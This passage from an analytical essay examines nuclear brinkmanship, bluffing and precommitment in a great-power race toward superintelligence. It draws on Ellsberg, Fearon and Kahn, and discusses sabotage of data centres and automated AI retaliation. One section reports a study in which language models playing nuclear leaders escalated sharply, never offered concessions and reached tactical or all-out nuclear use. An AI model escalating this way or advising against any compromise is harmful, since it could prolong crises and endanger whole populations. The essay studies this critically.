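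Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that winning the race would bring complete domination. They note that losing would be much less frightening without it, since the other countries could resist together and might catch up. The chance of domination could greatly affect a government's critical risk. If domination would be as bad as nuclear war, and a government sees a 60% chance that a rival's superintelligence would lead to domination, its critical risk is 60%. If better evidence lowered that chance to 20%, its critical risk would also fall to 20%.

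Cold War rhetoric is some evidence that governments fear defeat this much. Hendrycks and colleagues take the slogan "Better dead than Red" to mean that losing to an adversary seemed worse than risking nuclear war. They expect similar reasoning to lead officials in an AI race to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of their own systems. By contrast, the physicist Arthur Compton thought no one should accept more than a three-in-a-million risk that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere. Hendrycks and colleagues place that decision after Germany's defeat, when the Manhattan Project no longer had to fear a German bomb.

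A government willing to run a 20% risk of war can practise brinkmanship, even though it would not carry out a threat that meant certain ruin.

Ellsberg found a similar distinction while studying American decisions on Vietnam for the Pentagon Papers. *The Desperate Proposal Pattern* (Ellsberg, 1999) describes advisers who repeatedly persuaded leaders by arguing that only their plan had a chance of winning, without estimating how large that chance was or how bad failure would be. Those leaders behaved as if victory and defeat were the only outcomes and every defeat were equally bad.

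The defeat they feared was often personal, such as humiliation or loss of office. Ellsberg claims that leaders would accept some risk of catastrophe later to avoid a defeat that looked certain and near, though not that a sane leader would choose certain catastrophe. This suggests that threats to risk a disaster over AI could be serious even if threats to cause one were not. It also suggests that a rival could misjudge a leader's critical risk by considering only the national interest. Losing an AI race might be a loss of 20 for a country but look like ruin to a president who had promised to win it.

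Ellsberg's rule is too strong, however, because leaders sometimes accept humiliation to avoid a war. Khrushchev withdrew Soviet missiles from Cuba in 1962, and his colleagues removed him from power two years later.

### What uncertainty does to these beliefs

Nobody knows how likely superintelligence is to let one state dominate the rest, and there is no record of similar cases from which to estimate it. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, Ellsberg (1961) called this kind of uncertainty ambiguity and found that many people respond to it by acting as if the worst outcomes were somewhat more likely than their best estimates suggest. In the best-known example, people prefer betting on an urn with equal numbers of red and black balls to betting on one with an unknown mixture.

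A leader who reacted to AI in this way would behave more aggressively than the estimates justified. Suppose the best estimate of the chance of domination is 60%, but the leader acts as if it were 75%. The critical risk then rises from 60% to 75%, without any new evidence about the rival.

The risk of war in a crisis is also uncertain, but caution about that uncertainty makes a leader less willing to act. A leader with a critical risk of 60% would accept a step with an estimated 50% risk of war, but not if uncertainty made that risk feel like 65%. If equal pessimism about the rival's AI raised the leader's critical risk to 75%, the step would become acceptable again. Uncertainty could therefore make a leader bolder or more cautious, depending on whether the rival's AI or the crisis seems harder to predict. A government that has spent decades planning for nuclear crises but has never seen a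 superintelligence may find the AI more worrying.

Timing makes the threat harder to believe. A government is most certain that it has lost once the rival's superintelligence is working, but by then its nuclear weapons may no longer get through. If it acts earlier, it has to risk ruin over a danger that may never arrive. Suppose its estimate of the chance that the rival will dominate it would rise from 40% this year to 95% next year, but its chance of being able to retaliate would fall from nearly 100% to 30%. Next year the government would be much more desperate, but a nuclear strike would probably fail.

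A rival might therefore expect the state making the threat to hesitate too long. It might also fear that this state has noticed the problem and will act early, which would give the rival a reason to strike first.

### When fear of an attack takes over

In brinkmanship the danger comes from accidents, but governments in a crisis can also decide to attack. Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, asks how strongly a state must expect an attack before striking first looks better than waiting. The answer is

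(loss from striking first) / (loss from being struck first),

with both losses measured from peace. If striking first would cost a state 80 and being struck first would cost it 100, the state prefers to wait as long as it thinks the chance of an attack is below 80%.

Ellsberg also used the name "critical risk" for this threshold, but a low threshold for striking first makes a state quick to attack, while a low limit in brinkmanship makes it quick to give way.

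AI that helped a state find and destroy its rival's missiles would lower the state's threshold for striking first. If the state would now lose only 30 by striking first, it would attack once it thought the chance of being attacked was above 30%. Suppose the rival tries to win a dispute over AI by deliberately raising the state's estimate of that chance from 10% to 35%. The state would now attack, whereas before the improvement in AI the result would have been a period of tension. Brinkmanship is therefore much more dangerous when nuclear forces are vulnerable, even if neither side intends to start a war.

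Ellsberg applied the idea to a plan to put missiles in Europe at fixed, unprotected sites. The Soviet Union could have destroyed them in a surprise attack, so they would have added little to American retaliation. But they would have been useful in an American first strike, which would have given the United States more reason to attack and the Soviet Union more reason to attack first. An AI system that guided a first strike from a few exposed data centres could have the same effect. Submarines reduce the incentive to attack first, because they survive an attack without necessarily making a first strike more effective.

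### The record of nuclear threats

In *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (2013), the political scientists Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann conclude that nuclear weapons are poor tools of compellence, though they may still be good at deterring attacks. They studied more than 200 demands that states backed with military threats between 1918 and 2001. If a threat of ruin gives a state bargaining power, nuclear powers should have gotten their way more often than other states, but their demands succeeded about 20% of the time, compared with about 32% for other states.

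Their explanation is that threats work best when the threatener could take what it wants by force, or could punish the target with little harm to itself. Nuclear weapons are bad at seizing territory, and using them would do the threatener great harm. By this reasoning, a threat to sabotage a data centre should be more effective than a threat of nuclear war, because sabotage can remove at least part of what the threatener objects to and would harm the threatener less.

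Other researchers have found that nuclear weapons do help states in crises. Kyle Beardsley and Victor Asal, in *Winning with the Bomb* (2009), found that nuclear states were more likely to prevail against non-nuclear opponents. In *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (2013), Matthew Kroenig studied 20 crises between nuclear powers and found that the side with the larger arsenal achieved its aims a little over half the time, compared with about one time in six for the other side.

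Kroenig's explanation fits the theory of critical risk. If a larger arsenal reduces the threatener's loss in a nuclear war from 100 to 70, its critical risk rises from 60% to 86%, and it would outlast the rival whose limit was 67%. AI that only partly protected a state from retaliation could therefore change the outcome of a crisis, even if a splendid first strike remained impossible.

These studies disagree partly because they count different things. Sechser and Fuhrmann count explicit demands, most of which did not involve a threat to use nuclear weapons. A state that gives in before its rival makes a demand doesn't appear in their data, so they may miss some of the most effective threats. Kroenig counts crises, but only 20 of them, and the same few countries appear repeatedly. Each pair of opponents also appears twice, once from each side, so the number of observations makes the evidence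 look stronger than it is.

The historian Francis Gavin objects to relying on such counts at all. He thinks the confrontation over Berlin and Cuba between 1958 and 1962 may reveal more about nuclear crises than many minor disputes do. His objection is reasonable for AI, where the most interesting case is a confrontation between two great powers over something both consider vital. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* adds that the nuclear blackmail early strategists feared never happened, because the superpowers were cautious. That caution may not continue now that there are nine nuclear states.

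### Why Cuba worked and Vietnam did not

Washington pressured the Soviet Union into removing its missiles from Cuba in 1962 but could not make North Vietnam stop supporting the insurgency in the South in 1964 and 1965. Ellsberg (1970), who took part in both cases and later studied them, compares them in *"Coercive Diplomacy" in the Light of Vietnam*. North Vietnam was far weaker than the Soviet Union, so on military strength alone it should have been easier to coerce.

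Ellsberg explains the difference by critical risk, which is how sure the target must be that the threat is real before it yields. Moscow could remove its missiles from Cuba without endangering its government or society, so it didn't have to be very sure of the threat to yield. American threats were also believable, because the missiles alarmed the American public and Washington could have attacked the missiles quickly. North Vietnam had to be much surer before it would yield and found American threats less believable, and Washington had difficulty changing either.

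A rival's AI project looks more like North Vietnam than Cuba in most of these respects. It is on the rival's own territory, and its leaders may consider it vital to their country's future. Bombing might not destroy it either, since copies of the models could survive elsewhere. As with Cuba, though, a government that wanted to comply probably could, by ordering its companies to stop.

Even the missiles in Cuba would have been hard to eliminate. According to Ellsberg, the Americans counted about a third more missiles leaving the island after the crisis than their reconnaissance had found, so a successful strike on every known site would still have missed some. American intelligence could similarly fail to find some Chinese data centres.

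Kennedy paired his private ultimatum to Moscow with an assurance that American missiles would soon leave Turkey. In the worked example, suppose the threatener offers a concession that reduces the rival's loss from stopping from 60 to 10 but makes winning worth 20 less to the threatener. The rival's critical risk then falls from 67% to 25%, while the threatener's falls only from 60% to 50%, so the threatener can outlast the rival again.

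Kennedy later put the chance of the crisis leading to war at between one in three and even, according to his adviser Theodore Sorensen. If that was right, both governments accepted far more risk than the unworried rival's 17% limit. Brinkmanship can succeed without being a sensible policy to repeat. If five crises each carried a one-in-three risk of war, the chance of all five ending peacefully would be only about 13%.

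### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three language models, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in simulated crises. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in total. The fictional states resembled the Cold War superpowers, one with better technology and the other with larger conventional forces. Their disputes ranged from the credibility of an alliance to the survival of a government.

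On every turn, each model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced what it intended to do and chose what it would actually do, without seeing the opponent's choice. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Nuclear-level actions carried a 5–15% chance of an accident that made them more severe than the model had intended, and only the side that had the accident knew it was accidental.

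Threats usually failed. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of the 268 nuclear-level actions, which included alerts as well as nuclear strikes. At the threshold of tactical nuclear use, they de-escalated only 18% of the time. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions or surrendering, although models sometimes reduced their level of violence. Tactical nuclear weapons appeared in 95% of the games.

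All-out nuclear war occurred three times in the simulations. Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme attack or threat, and an accident escalated it to all-out war. Those two cases resemble Schelling's idea that a crisis can end in a disaster nobody chose.

GPT-5.2 was restrained and lost every game against other models when there was no deadline, but it won 75% of its games when there was one, often by escalating sharply near the end. A deadline can turn a vague danger of losing into certain defeat, and Ellsberg found that leaders were more willing to gamble when defeat was certain. A government that knew its rival would have superintelligence in six months might react similarly. But Payne notes that deadlines appeared only in certain scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the difference.

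Believing the opponent's threats didn't reliably produce restraint either. When Claude played itself, each side rated the other highly credible, yet they used nuclear weapons by the fourth turn and the game ended on the seventh. Two copies of GPT-5.2 also rated each other credible, but their game lasted all 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. Each model played itself only once, so these outcomes could be specific to the scenario.

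The 25% figure is weak evidence about real deterrence because of the game's rules. The side that escalated further generally gained territory, and a side with enough territory won. Some scenarios also told a model that its opportunity might not come again. Mutual destruction ended the game only if both sides launched all-out nuclear attacks on the same turn, and every game had a winner, including those that reached all-out war. For a model trying to win, the penalty for disaster was therefore much smaller than the 100 in the worked example. The theory of critical risk also predicts that few players will give way when the penalty is smaller.

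The 268 actions came from only 21 games, so they are not 268 independent tests. A comparison with how often opponents de-escalated after conventional attacks would also help, because a player that was already escalating might have continued whatever its opponent did. Payne acknowledges that the tournament was too small to establish every finding with confidence, and newer models have replaced the three that played.

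Language models also may not behave like human leaders. Payne cites earlier work by Max Lamparth and colleagues, who found language models more aggressive than national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The results are more directly relevant to governments that might ask models for advice. A model that never recommends a concession could prolong a crisis even if the leader would have been willing to make one.

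## Bluffing and precommitment

Governments, like the language models in Payne's simulated crises, can announce one thing and do another, so their rivals cannot assume that a threat is sincere. A government might exploit this by bluffing. One that intends to carry out its threat has to convince rivals of that, and may try to do so by making the threat hard to back out of.

### Why words carry little information

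Governments have several reasons to misstate their strength and resolve. As Fearon explains, exaggeration may deter a challenge or win a concession. Concealment can also be useful, because revealing a weapon may help the enemy prepare for it, and a government that admits it is ready to fight may look like the aggressor.

In Fearon's model, one state announces what it would fight for, and a second state then decides how much to take. If the second state took less whenever the first sounded determined, the first would always sound determined, even when it would give in. The second state therefore learns nothing from the announcement and takes as much as it would have anyway, so the risk of war stays the same.

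Fearon's example is July 1914. On 18 July, the German foreign secretary, Jagow, told Germany's ambassador in London to expect "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Three days later, the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia could not tolerate threats or military measures against Serbia. The warning was true, but it did little to change German leaders' minds because Russia would have said the same thing if it were bluffing.

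The German chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, was meanwhile hiding how strongly Germany supported Austria, so that Germany would not look like the aggressor. To keep this hidden, he avoided asking the British directly what they would do. The British foreign secretary may not have seen the need for a stronger warning until 29 July, when it was much harder for Germany and Austria to back down. A Chinese warning that an American bid for superintelligence would mean war could meet the same disbelief, even if sincere.

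### How often a state can bluff

Threats can work even when some are empty, as long as bluffing is not too common. Suppose that one state in five would carry out its threat, and the target cannot tell which states those are. The target gives way only if it thinks the threat is at least 40% likely to be real, which was the threshold in the earlier deterrence calculation when holding back lowered the state's payoff by 30.

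The determined fifth always make the threat. If each of the others bluffs with probability b, the share of threats that are real is

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × b).

| How often the other four fifths bluff | Threats that are real | Target needing 40% | Target needing 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 100% | Gives way | Gives way |
| 37.5% of the time | 40% | Just willing to give way | Gives way |
| Half the time | 33% | Defies the threat | Gives way |
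| Always | 20% | Defies the threat | Gives way |

With a 40% threshold, states can bluff at most 37.5% of the time before threats stop working. But if every threat worked, every state would bluff, and the target would start to ignore all threats. States that lose something when caught would then stop bluffing, and the target would have reason to believe threats again.

In equilibrium, states without resolve bluff exactly 37.5% of the time. This leaves the target indifferent between giving way and standing firm, and it gives way only some of the time. If a successful bluff gains 60 and a caught bluff loses 20, bluffing breaks even when the target gives way a quarter of the time. If a caught bluff loses 60, the target gives way half the time. If a caught bluff loses nothing, every state without resolve bluffs and no threat works, which is Fearon's result about cheap talk.

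Bluffing also hurts states that mean their threats. When the penalty for being caught bluffing is 20, the target defies such a state three times out of four, and the state then has to carry out a threat it would rather not have used.

If the target instead loses nothing by holding back, its threshold is only 10%. Even if every state that wouldn't follow through makes the threat anyway, 20% of threats are real, so the target always gives way. It knows that most threats are empty but doesn't think defiance is worth the risk. Reducing what the target loses by complying therefore helps a threat to work even if it is a bluff.

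### Tying hands and sinking costs

A determined state can try to show its resolve by doing something a bluffer would not do. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two such signals. A leader ties hands by setting up a penalty that applies only if the leader backs down, usually by making a public vow that voters would punish the leader for breaking. A leader sinks costs by taking a step, such as mobilising troops, that must be paid for up front whatever happens afterwards.

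In the earlier example, a threatener loses 60 if its rival obtains superintelligence and 100 in a nuclear war. Its threat to fight is a bluff, because it prefers −60 to −100. But if it publicly vows to fight and would lose another 50 by breaking the vow, backing down is worth −110, so it prefers to fight. The vow makes the threat real, and the threatener loses nothing if the rival stops.

Sinking costs doesn't change whether a state would rather fight or back down, so it works only by revealing what kind of state is making the threat. A more determined state than this one would lose 120 if the rival succeeded, and would therefore fight. It would spend 70 on preparations if that persuaded the rival to stop, because it would otherwise lose 100 in a war. The bluffer would rather accept its loss of 60 than spend 70. The rival can therefore infer that a state willing to spend 70 would carry out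 its threat.

In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying hands, but this also makes war more likely. In the example, a state that makes a vow loses nothing if the vow works, whereas a state that gives up the 70 loses it either way. But if the vow fails, a state that would otherwise have backed down goes to war.

Leaders never bluff in the equilibria of Fearon's model, and Fearon calls it a puzzle that real leaders sometimes do. Slantchev (2005) offers one answer in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*. Mobilising troops sinks costs, because it costs money, and ties hands, because it improves a state's chances if war comes. Once a model includes both effects, bluffing is possible in equilibrium.

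Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, looked at crises since 1945 and found hardly any evidence that leaders suffer for backing down. One reason, according to the summary of a seminar on the paper (Snyder 2010), is that leaders think it imprudent to make threats that clearly commit them. This makes the record hard to interpret. Duck of Minerva's *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don't Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy* points out that leaders are less likely to make an empty threat the more they expect to suffer for it. The cases in which voters would have been angriest may therefore never have happened.

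Survey experiments avoid that problem, though they measure what people say about imaginary leaders. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) cites an experiment by Smetana, Vranka and Rosendorf in which Americans punished leaders for abandoning explicit nuclear threats but not ambiguous ones. Leaders can therefore protect themselves by keeping their threats vague, but vague threats are less convincing.

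The political scientist Dan Reiter argues in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* (2025) that states nearly always avoid tying their hands because they fear being dragged into the wrong war, and that they prefer to sink costs. Every alliance treaty since 1945, for instance, contains language flexible enough to let a member stay out of an ally's war. Reiter also argues that states never deliberately created a real risk of accidental war during the Cold War, and that the Cuban missile crisis was much less dangerous than most people believe. If so, Kennedy was far too high when he put the chance of war at between one in three and even.

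Reiter argues that leaders avoid some commitments that tie their hands because those commitments would bind them. Leaders who make threats over AI have an additional way out. A president who vowed to stop a Chinese intelligence recursion could later say that the evidence was unclear, and few voters would be able to judge. A vow to respond to something everyone can see, such as a missile strike on a data centre, would be harder to escape.

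### Exaggerating progress in AI

Governments can also mislead rivals about how far their AI has advanced. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) examine how knowledge of a rival's capability affects a race. In their model, two states differ in capability, and each gives up some performance to make its technology safer. The state with the better remaining performance is more likely to win. The winner deploys its technology, and the technology's safety level is the chance that deployment does not cause a disaster for both states.

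How much a small lead matters depends on the race's "decisiveness", m. A state whose performance is 0.2 better than its rival's has a 60% chance of winning if m is 2 and a 98% chance if m is 20. The model also includes enmity, η, which measures how much a state minds losing. If the race is completely decisive and both capabilities are public, the leader's safety level is

lead in capability / η,

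up to a maximum of 100%. With η = 0.9, a leader that is 0.09 ahead chooses a safety level of only 10%. At 0.45 ahead it chooses 50%, and at 0.9 ahead it takes no risk at all. Openness therefore calms a race between states that are far apart and makes a close race more reckless. On average, public information is safer than private information unless the race is highly decisive. In the paper's illustrated case, with η = 0.9, the change comes at m = 6.

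Emery-Xu and colleagues use the model to explain why Khrushchev's exaggeration of Soviet missile production backfired. In October 1957, he said that Soviet factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", hoping that the Americans would think they were hopelessly behind and make concessions. The US Air Force did privately conclude that the Soviet Union was far ahead, but the United States responded by building missiles as fast as it could. By 1961 it had 40 long-range missiles to the Soviet Union's four, and by 1965 it had more than 1,000.

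Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that the United States raced after Khrushchev's boast because the Soviets failed to back it up, which left the Americans worried but unsure. They contrast this with Sputnik, the satellite that openly showed what Soviet rockets could do. The United States raced after Sputnik too, and they attribute this to the smaller gap. But the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in the same month as the boast, so it is hard to separate the American responses to the two. States in the model also cannot lie, since their capabilities are either unknown, private or public, so the model only indirectly supports conclusions about bluffing.

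An exaggerated claim about AI could deter a rival from racing if the rival thought it could never catch up and would be safe in second place. But a rival that expected to be dominated would have more reason to race, or to attack. In the earlier model of preventive war, a declining state had no reason to attack if its rival's later chance of winning was 80%, but at 90% it attacked if its expected losses from war were low enough. An exaggerated claim that raised the declining state's estimate from 80% to 90% could therefore start a war.

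An American company that exaggerates its AI progress to impress investors could accidentally alarm Beijing. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers connected the abilities of Google DeepMind, which built the Go-playing system AlphaGo, with American state power. Officials in Washington might find it hard to correct the exaggeration believably, because they would also want to play down a real breakthrough.

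### Hiding progress

South Africa's nuclear programme shows how secrecy can keep rivals from racing. The country assembled its first nuclear weapon in 1979 and built five more by 1990. The United States was suspicious enough to stop supplying nuclear fuel, but according to Emery-Xu and colleagues, no outsider knew how far the programme had got, and no rival raced to match it.

While a capability stays hidden, it provokes no one but also deters no one. Its discovery could be more dangerous than steady, visible progress, because a sudden shift in power makes preventive attack more attractive.

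Secrecy can also conceal weakness. The United States built the atomic bomb partly because it feared a German one, and Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known Germany would fail. Similarly, a stalled Chinese AI project might spur on American developers if nobody could inspect it.

If hiding is common, even states with nothing to hide become less believable. Suppose one rival in ten has a secret superintelligence project. If half of those projects would show visible signs, seeing none lowers the chance that a given rival has one from 10% to about 5%. If every project could stay hidden, seeing no signs would leave the chance at 10%.

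### Claiming an ability to sabotage

A government might also claim that it has already broken into a rival's data centres and can disable them at will. Revealing the break-in would prove the claim, but the rival's engineers would then remove the intruder. This is an extreme case of Fearon's point that revealing a capability can weaken it.

A state that publicly threatens to use its secret access to a rival's systems risks losing that access. Suppose the access is worth 50, and the threat gives the rival a 40% chance of finding it. A state that really has access loses 20 on average by making the threat, while a bluffer has no access to lose. This makes the threat a poor signal, because a useful one would hurt a bluffer more than a sincere state. The rival should therefore suspect that most states making such threats are bluffing.

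A state with several ways into a rival's systems could demonstrate its access by using one to cause minor damage and keeping the rest in reserve. This resembles the early warning sabotage that Hendrycks and Khoja favour. A state with no access could not make such a demonstration, but a state with only one way in could bluff by using it up and pretending to have more.

Of the three AI bluffs, a false claim of sabotage seems the most likely to deter, at least when the rival has little to lose by complying. It threatens the rival's project without suggesting that the bluffing state is about to dominate the world. But the rival might respond by searching its systems, disconnecting them from outside networks or moving the work to a secret site. A claim to have broken into nuclear command systems would be much more dangerous, because the rival might fear losing its ability to retaliate, and so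 prepare to launch on warning.

### Machines that remove the choice

A state could go further than a vow by precommitting, which means arranging for its threat to be carried out automatically. In the purest form of precommitment, nobody can call it off. A precommitment deters only if the rival can verify it and the state cannot secretly reverse it. But the harder it is to reverse, the more damage a false alarm can do.

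The RAND strategist Herman Kahn took precommitment to its extreme in 1960, in a passage that Air Force Magazine reprinted in *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (Kahn 2014). Kahn imagined spending $10 billion on a device buried deep underground and connected by computer to hundreds of sensors. The device would destroy all human life if five nuclear bombs exploded over the United States. The Soviet Union would have no doubt about the retaliation if it believed the machine had no hidden off switch, but a coding error would kill everyone.

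Kahn described the machine to show what was wrong with relying on automatic retaliation. He thought most decision-makers would rather accept a large risk of surprise attack, or accommodate the enemy to the point of surrender, than buy such a machine.

The Soviet Union later built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, which left the final decision to a person, though it is often described as automatic. Once switched on, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it found them, it checked for a working link to the leadership. Authority to launch passed to "a lowly bunker officer", as Engadget's *Hitting the Books* puts it, only if the link was dead. *Leaders without Reason and Machines without Souls* (Reiter, 2025) concludes that no state, including the Soviet Union, has given a computer the power to start a war on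 its own.

Perimeter was a poor way to publicly commit the Soviet Union to retaliation, because Moscow did not announce it and Western governments could not inspect it. Soviet leaders could also leave it switched off. It may have been valuable because it reassured them that retaliation would follow even if they died, which would have given them less reason to launch on a doubtful warning. A false radar signal alone could not set it off, but a real nuclear accident combined with a communications failure might have left the officer to decide whether to launch.

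In 2019, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin proposed that the United States develop its own automated response system using AI. They argued that hypersonic weapons, stealthy cruise missiles and underwater drones leave a president too little time to decide. Because Congress would have to fund the system, other countries would probably learn that it existed, but not how engineers had programmed it. Congress or a later president could also abolish it.

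A system that had to respond before the first missile landed would have to rely on warnings, so false alarms would be more dangerous than they were for Perimeter. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system wrongly indicated an American attack. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the warning a computer error and did not report it to his superiors. An automatic system would have no one to make that judgment unless its designers added a human check, which would make it less automatic.

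Better AI might recognise more false alarms, but it would have no examples of a real attack to learn from, because there has never been a nuclear war. Selective data can also mislead a computer. A Soviet program called VRYAN estimated the risk of an American first strike from information that mostly confirmed its makers' fears, and it contributed to a nuclear scare in 1983. An enemy might also feed false signals to a warning system.

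Delegating launch authority to military commanders is an older way to make retaliation more certain. American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan did this in various circumstances. Eisenhower kept his delegation secret, so it could not deter the Soviet Union, though it could help American forces fight. A president can withdraw such authority while communications work, and a commander can question a false alarm. But the more people who can launch, the greater the chance that one of them makes a mistake or disobeys.

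### Whether people believe an automatic threat

Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether a threat is more convincing when a machine decides whether to carry it out. In their scenario, Russia invades Estonia in 2030, and Putin warns NATO not to attack Russian forces there with missiles or aircraft. Some participants read that Putin would decide whether to respond with nuclear weapons, while others read that an AI system would launch them automatically.

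Among 800 members of the British public, the automatic threat raised the perceived chance of nuclear use by about 12 percentage points. It also raised the share strongly opposed to defying Putin from 11% to 20%. Participants also thought an accidental launch was more likely, which could help a state trying to frighten its rival. In another experiment with about 1,060 people and less emphatic wording, the automatic threat was still more believable, but the effect on willingness to defy it was not statistically significant.

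British members of Parliament reacted differently. The 117 who took part put the chance of nuclear use at about 39% in both versions, but they were about nine percentage points less likely to support defying the automatic threat. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the members may have felt less sure of their estimates when a computer was in charge, or thought it would be easier to justify to voters a decision to back down.

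These results probably overstate what automation could achieve in a real crisis. In the scenario, British and American intelligence had confirmed that the system was on. A real government would have to find that out, and it could never be sure that Putin had no way to stop the launch. Showing foreign inspectors the code might reduce this doubt, but it could also help them disable the system.

The political obstacles are also large. AI Frontiers notes that American law calls for keeping a human in the loop for nuclear decisions, and argues that leaders are too attached to their own authority to hand it to a machine. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests from the Chinese military found none for AI to make nuclear decisions, although a secret project might not appear in published requests. Schwartz and Horowitz list China, France, Britain and the United States, but not Russia, as having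 made commitments to limit AI in nuclear command.

Automatic retaliation could be more tempting below the nuclear level. A government might program AI agents to sabotage a rival's data centres as soon as they detected a forbidden training run. In the earlier detection example, about 70% of alarms were false. Officials could send inspectors before acting on an alarm, but an automatic system would attack many innocent projects.

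### When both sides hurry to commit

Precommitment works best for whoever does it first. In a game of chicken, a driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel forces the other to swerve, but if both do this at the same moment, they crash.

Suppose that a state gains 20 if it alone commits to fighting and loses 20 if only its rival commits. If both commit, each loses 100. With c as the chance that the rival is committing at the same time, a state prefers to commit when

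(1 − c) × 20 − c × 100 > −c × 20,

which means when c is below 20%. In the symmetric equilibrium, each commits 20% of the time, and there is a 4% chance that both do. If being left behind costs 60 instead of 20, each commits a third of the time, and the chance of disaster rises to 11%. Fear of losing an AI race would therefore make a collision more likely, even though the collision itself was no less terrible.

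If the slower state could see its rival's commitment before making its own, it would give way and there would be no collision. But this rewards committing first, so both states have a reason to act before properly checking what the other is doing. Kahn expected the same problem with a machine that enforced a list of forbidden acts. Each side would hurry to publish its list first, and the first rule on each list would probably forbid the other side from building such a machine.

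Commitments that states delegate to AI systems could conflict. Washington might program its systems to sabotage any Chinese project that automated AI research, while Beijing programmed its own to answer any sabotage with an attack on the American power grid. Each threat might be a reasonable deterrent alone, but together they would turn one false alarm about a Chinese data centre into an attack on the United States before either president could intervene.

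A commitment can also cause disaster if the other side mistakes it for a bluff. On 26 July 1914, Bethmann Hollweg worried that France and Britain might not really believe that German mobilisation meant war, and might support Russia as a bluff of their own. Governments could reduce this danger by announcing an automatic response well before switching it on, so that rivals have time to object or change course. But a state in a hurry to commit first would be reluctant to wait.

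Kahn thought neither superpower would build a doomsday machine, partly because both had much to lose and were fairly satisfied with the world as it was. A nuclear state that expected a rival's superintelligence to leave it powerless would be much less satisfied. Reiter's evidence that leaders keep their options open comes mostly from governments that expected to survive if they backed down, so it is a weaker guide to what such a state would do.

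## Promising not to exploit a lead

Threats do little to deter a government that expects a rival's superintelligence to leave it powerless. In the earlier deterrence calculation, no threat could deter a state that expected to lose 90 by holding back, but a chance of punishment above 40% could deter one that expected to lose only 30. A leading state that wants to protect its data centres may therefore need to reassure its rivals as well as threaten them.

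Patell and Guest examine how the United States might adopt a strategy they call restraint, a credible promise not to use superior AI to threaten another state's survival, even if that would be easy. They argue that governments should weigh restraint against other ways to avoid a preventive war, but don't claim it is the best one. A war with a near-equal would badly harm even the winner, they argue, so avoiding one could be worth more to the United States than the ability to dominate. This is their answer to Americans who might object to making concessions to an adversary. During the Cold War, the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than for winning a nuclear war.

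### Why the promise is hard to believe

Nobody can force a state to keep its promises once it has become much stronger. This is the commitment problem behind preventive war, and Patell and Guest describe two ways AI makes it worse.

One difficulty, called the power shift problem, is that a cost that seems large today may seem small compared with the gains from dominance. Suppose a government agrees to forfeit a tenth of its country's current annual output if it attacks. If AI then makes the economy ten times larger, the penalty shrinks to a hundredth of annual output, while the attack might bring lasting control over every other country. Good behaviour today is also weak evidence of how a state would use such a lead, because it may respect its neighbours only while they can resist.

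The other is the type shift problem, which is that intentions can change. Voters may elect a more aggressive president, or the same president may become more ambitious as dominance comes within reach. No official has ever held that much power, so rivals may assume that a president who gained it would abuse it.

### When breaking the promise costs enough

Patell and Guest adapt Fearon's model of signalling so that the signal shows restraint instead of resolve. The leading state is about to gain a decisive advantage. It is either restrained, and would gain nothing from dominating its rival, or aggressive. Only the leader knows which. It ties its hands by publicly promising not to exploit its advantage, and it loses an amount m if it breaks the promise. The rival then decides whether to attack while it still can. If the rival waits, the leader gains its advantage and decides whether to exploit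 it.

Suppose each side would lose 20 units in a war, and dominance would be worth 100 units to an aggressive leader and leave the rival 100 units worse off.

| | Restrained leader | Aggressive leader | Rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival attacks | −20 | −20 | −20 |
| Rival waits, leader keeps its promise | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rival waits, leader breaks its promise | −m | 100 − m | −100 |

Start with the leader's final choice. A restrained leader keeps its promise. An aggressive leader compares 100 − m with zero. If breaking the promise would cost it 60, it still gains 40 by doing so. A rival that knew it faced such a leader would attack, because it would rather lose 20 in a war than 100 by waiting. If breaking the promise would cost 100 or more, even an aggressive leader gains nothing by it, and the rival can safely wait. With V as the value of dominance to an aggressive leader, the promise is binding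 only if

m ≥ V.

The rival cannot tell from the promise which kind of leader it faces. If only restrained leaders made the promise, the rival would trust any leader that made it. An aggressive leader would then make it too, because doing so would avoid a war that would lower its payoff by 20, and it could decide later whether to keep its word. Both kinds of leader therefore make the same promise. If the promise works, it does so by changing what an aggressive leader would do later.

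Patell and Guest find one exception, which arises when an aggressive leader worries that its rival will catch up and become dangerous if the leader leaves its advantage unused. If the leader counts this as a loss of at least 20, and the penalty for breaking the promise is at least 120, it would rather fight now than make the promise. Refusing the promise then identifies leaders as aggressive, but those leaders end up in the war it was meant to prevent. A milder worry makes the promise harder to secure. If the leader counts an unused advantage as a loss of 10, the penalty has to be 110.

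Breaking an ordinary promise is unlikely to carry a penalty this large. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country gained from it. Other governments usually punish broken promises by refusing to cooperate later, but a state that dominated them would not need their cooperation. Patell and Guest think there would be some penalty, because Americans might prefer leading a prosperous world to ruling a hostile one. But they think it would probably not be enough by itself.

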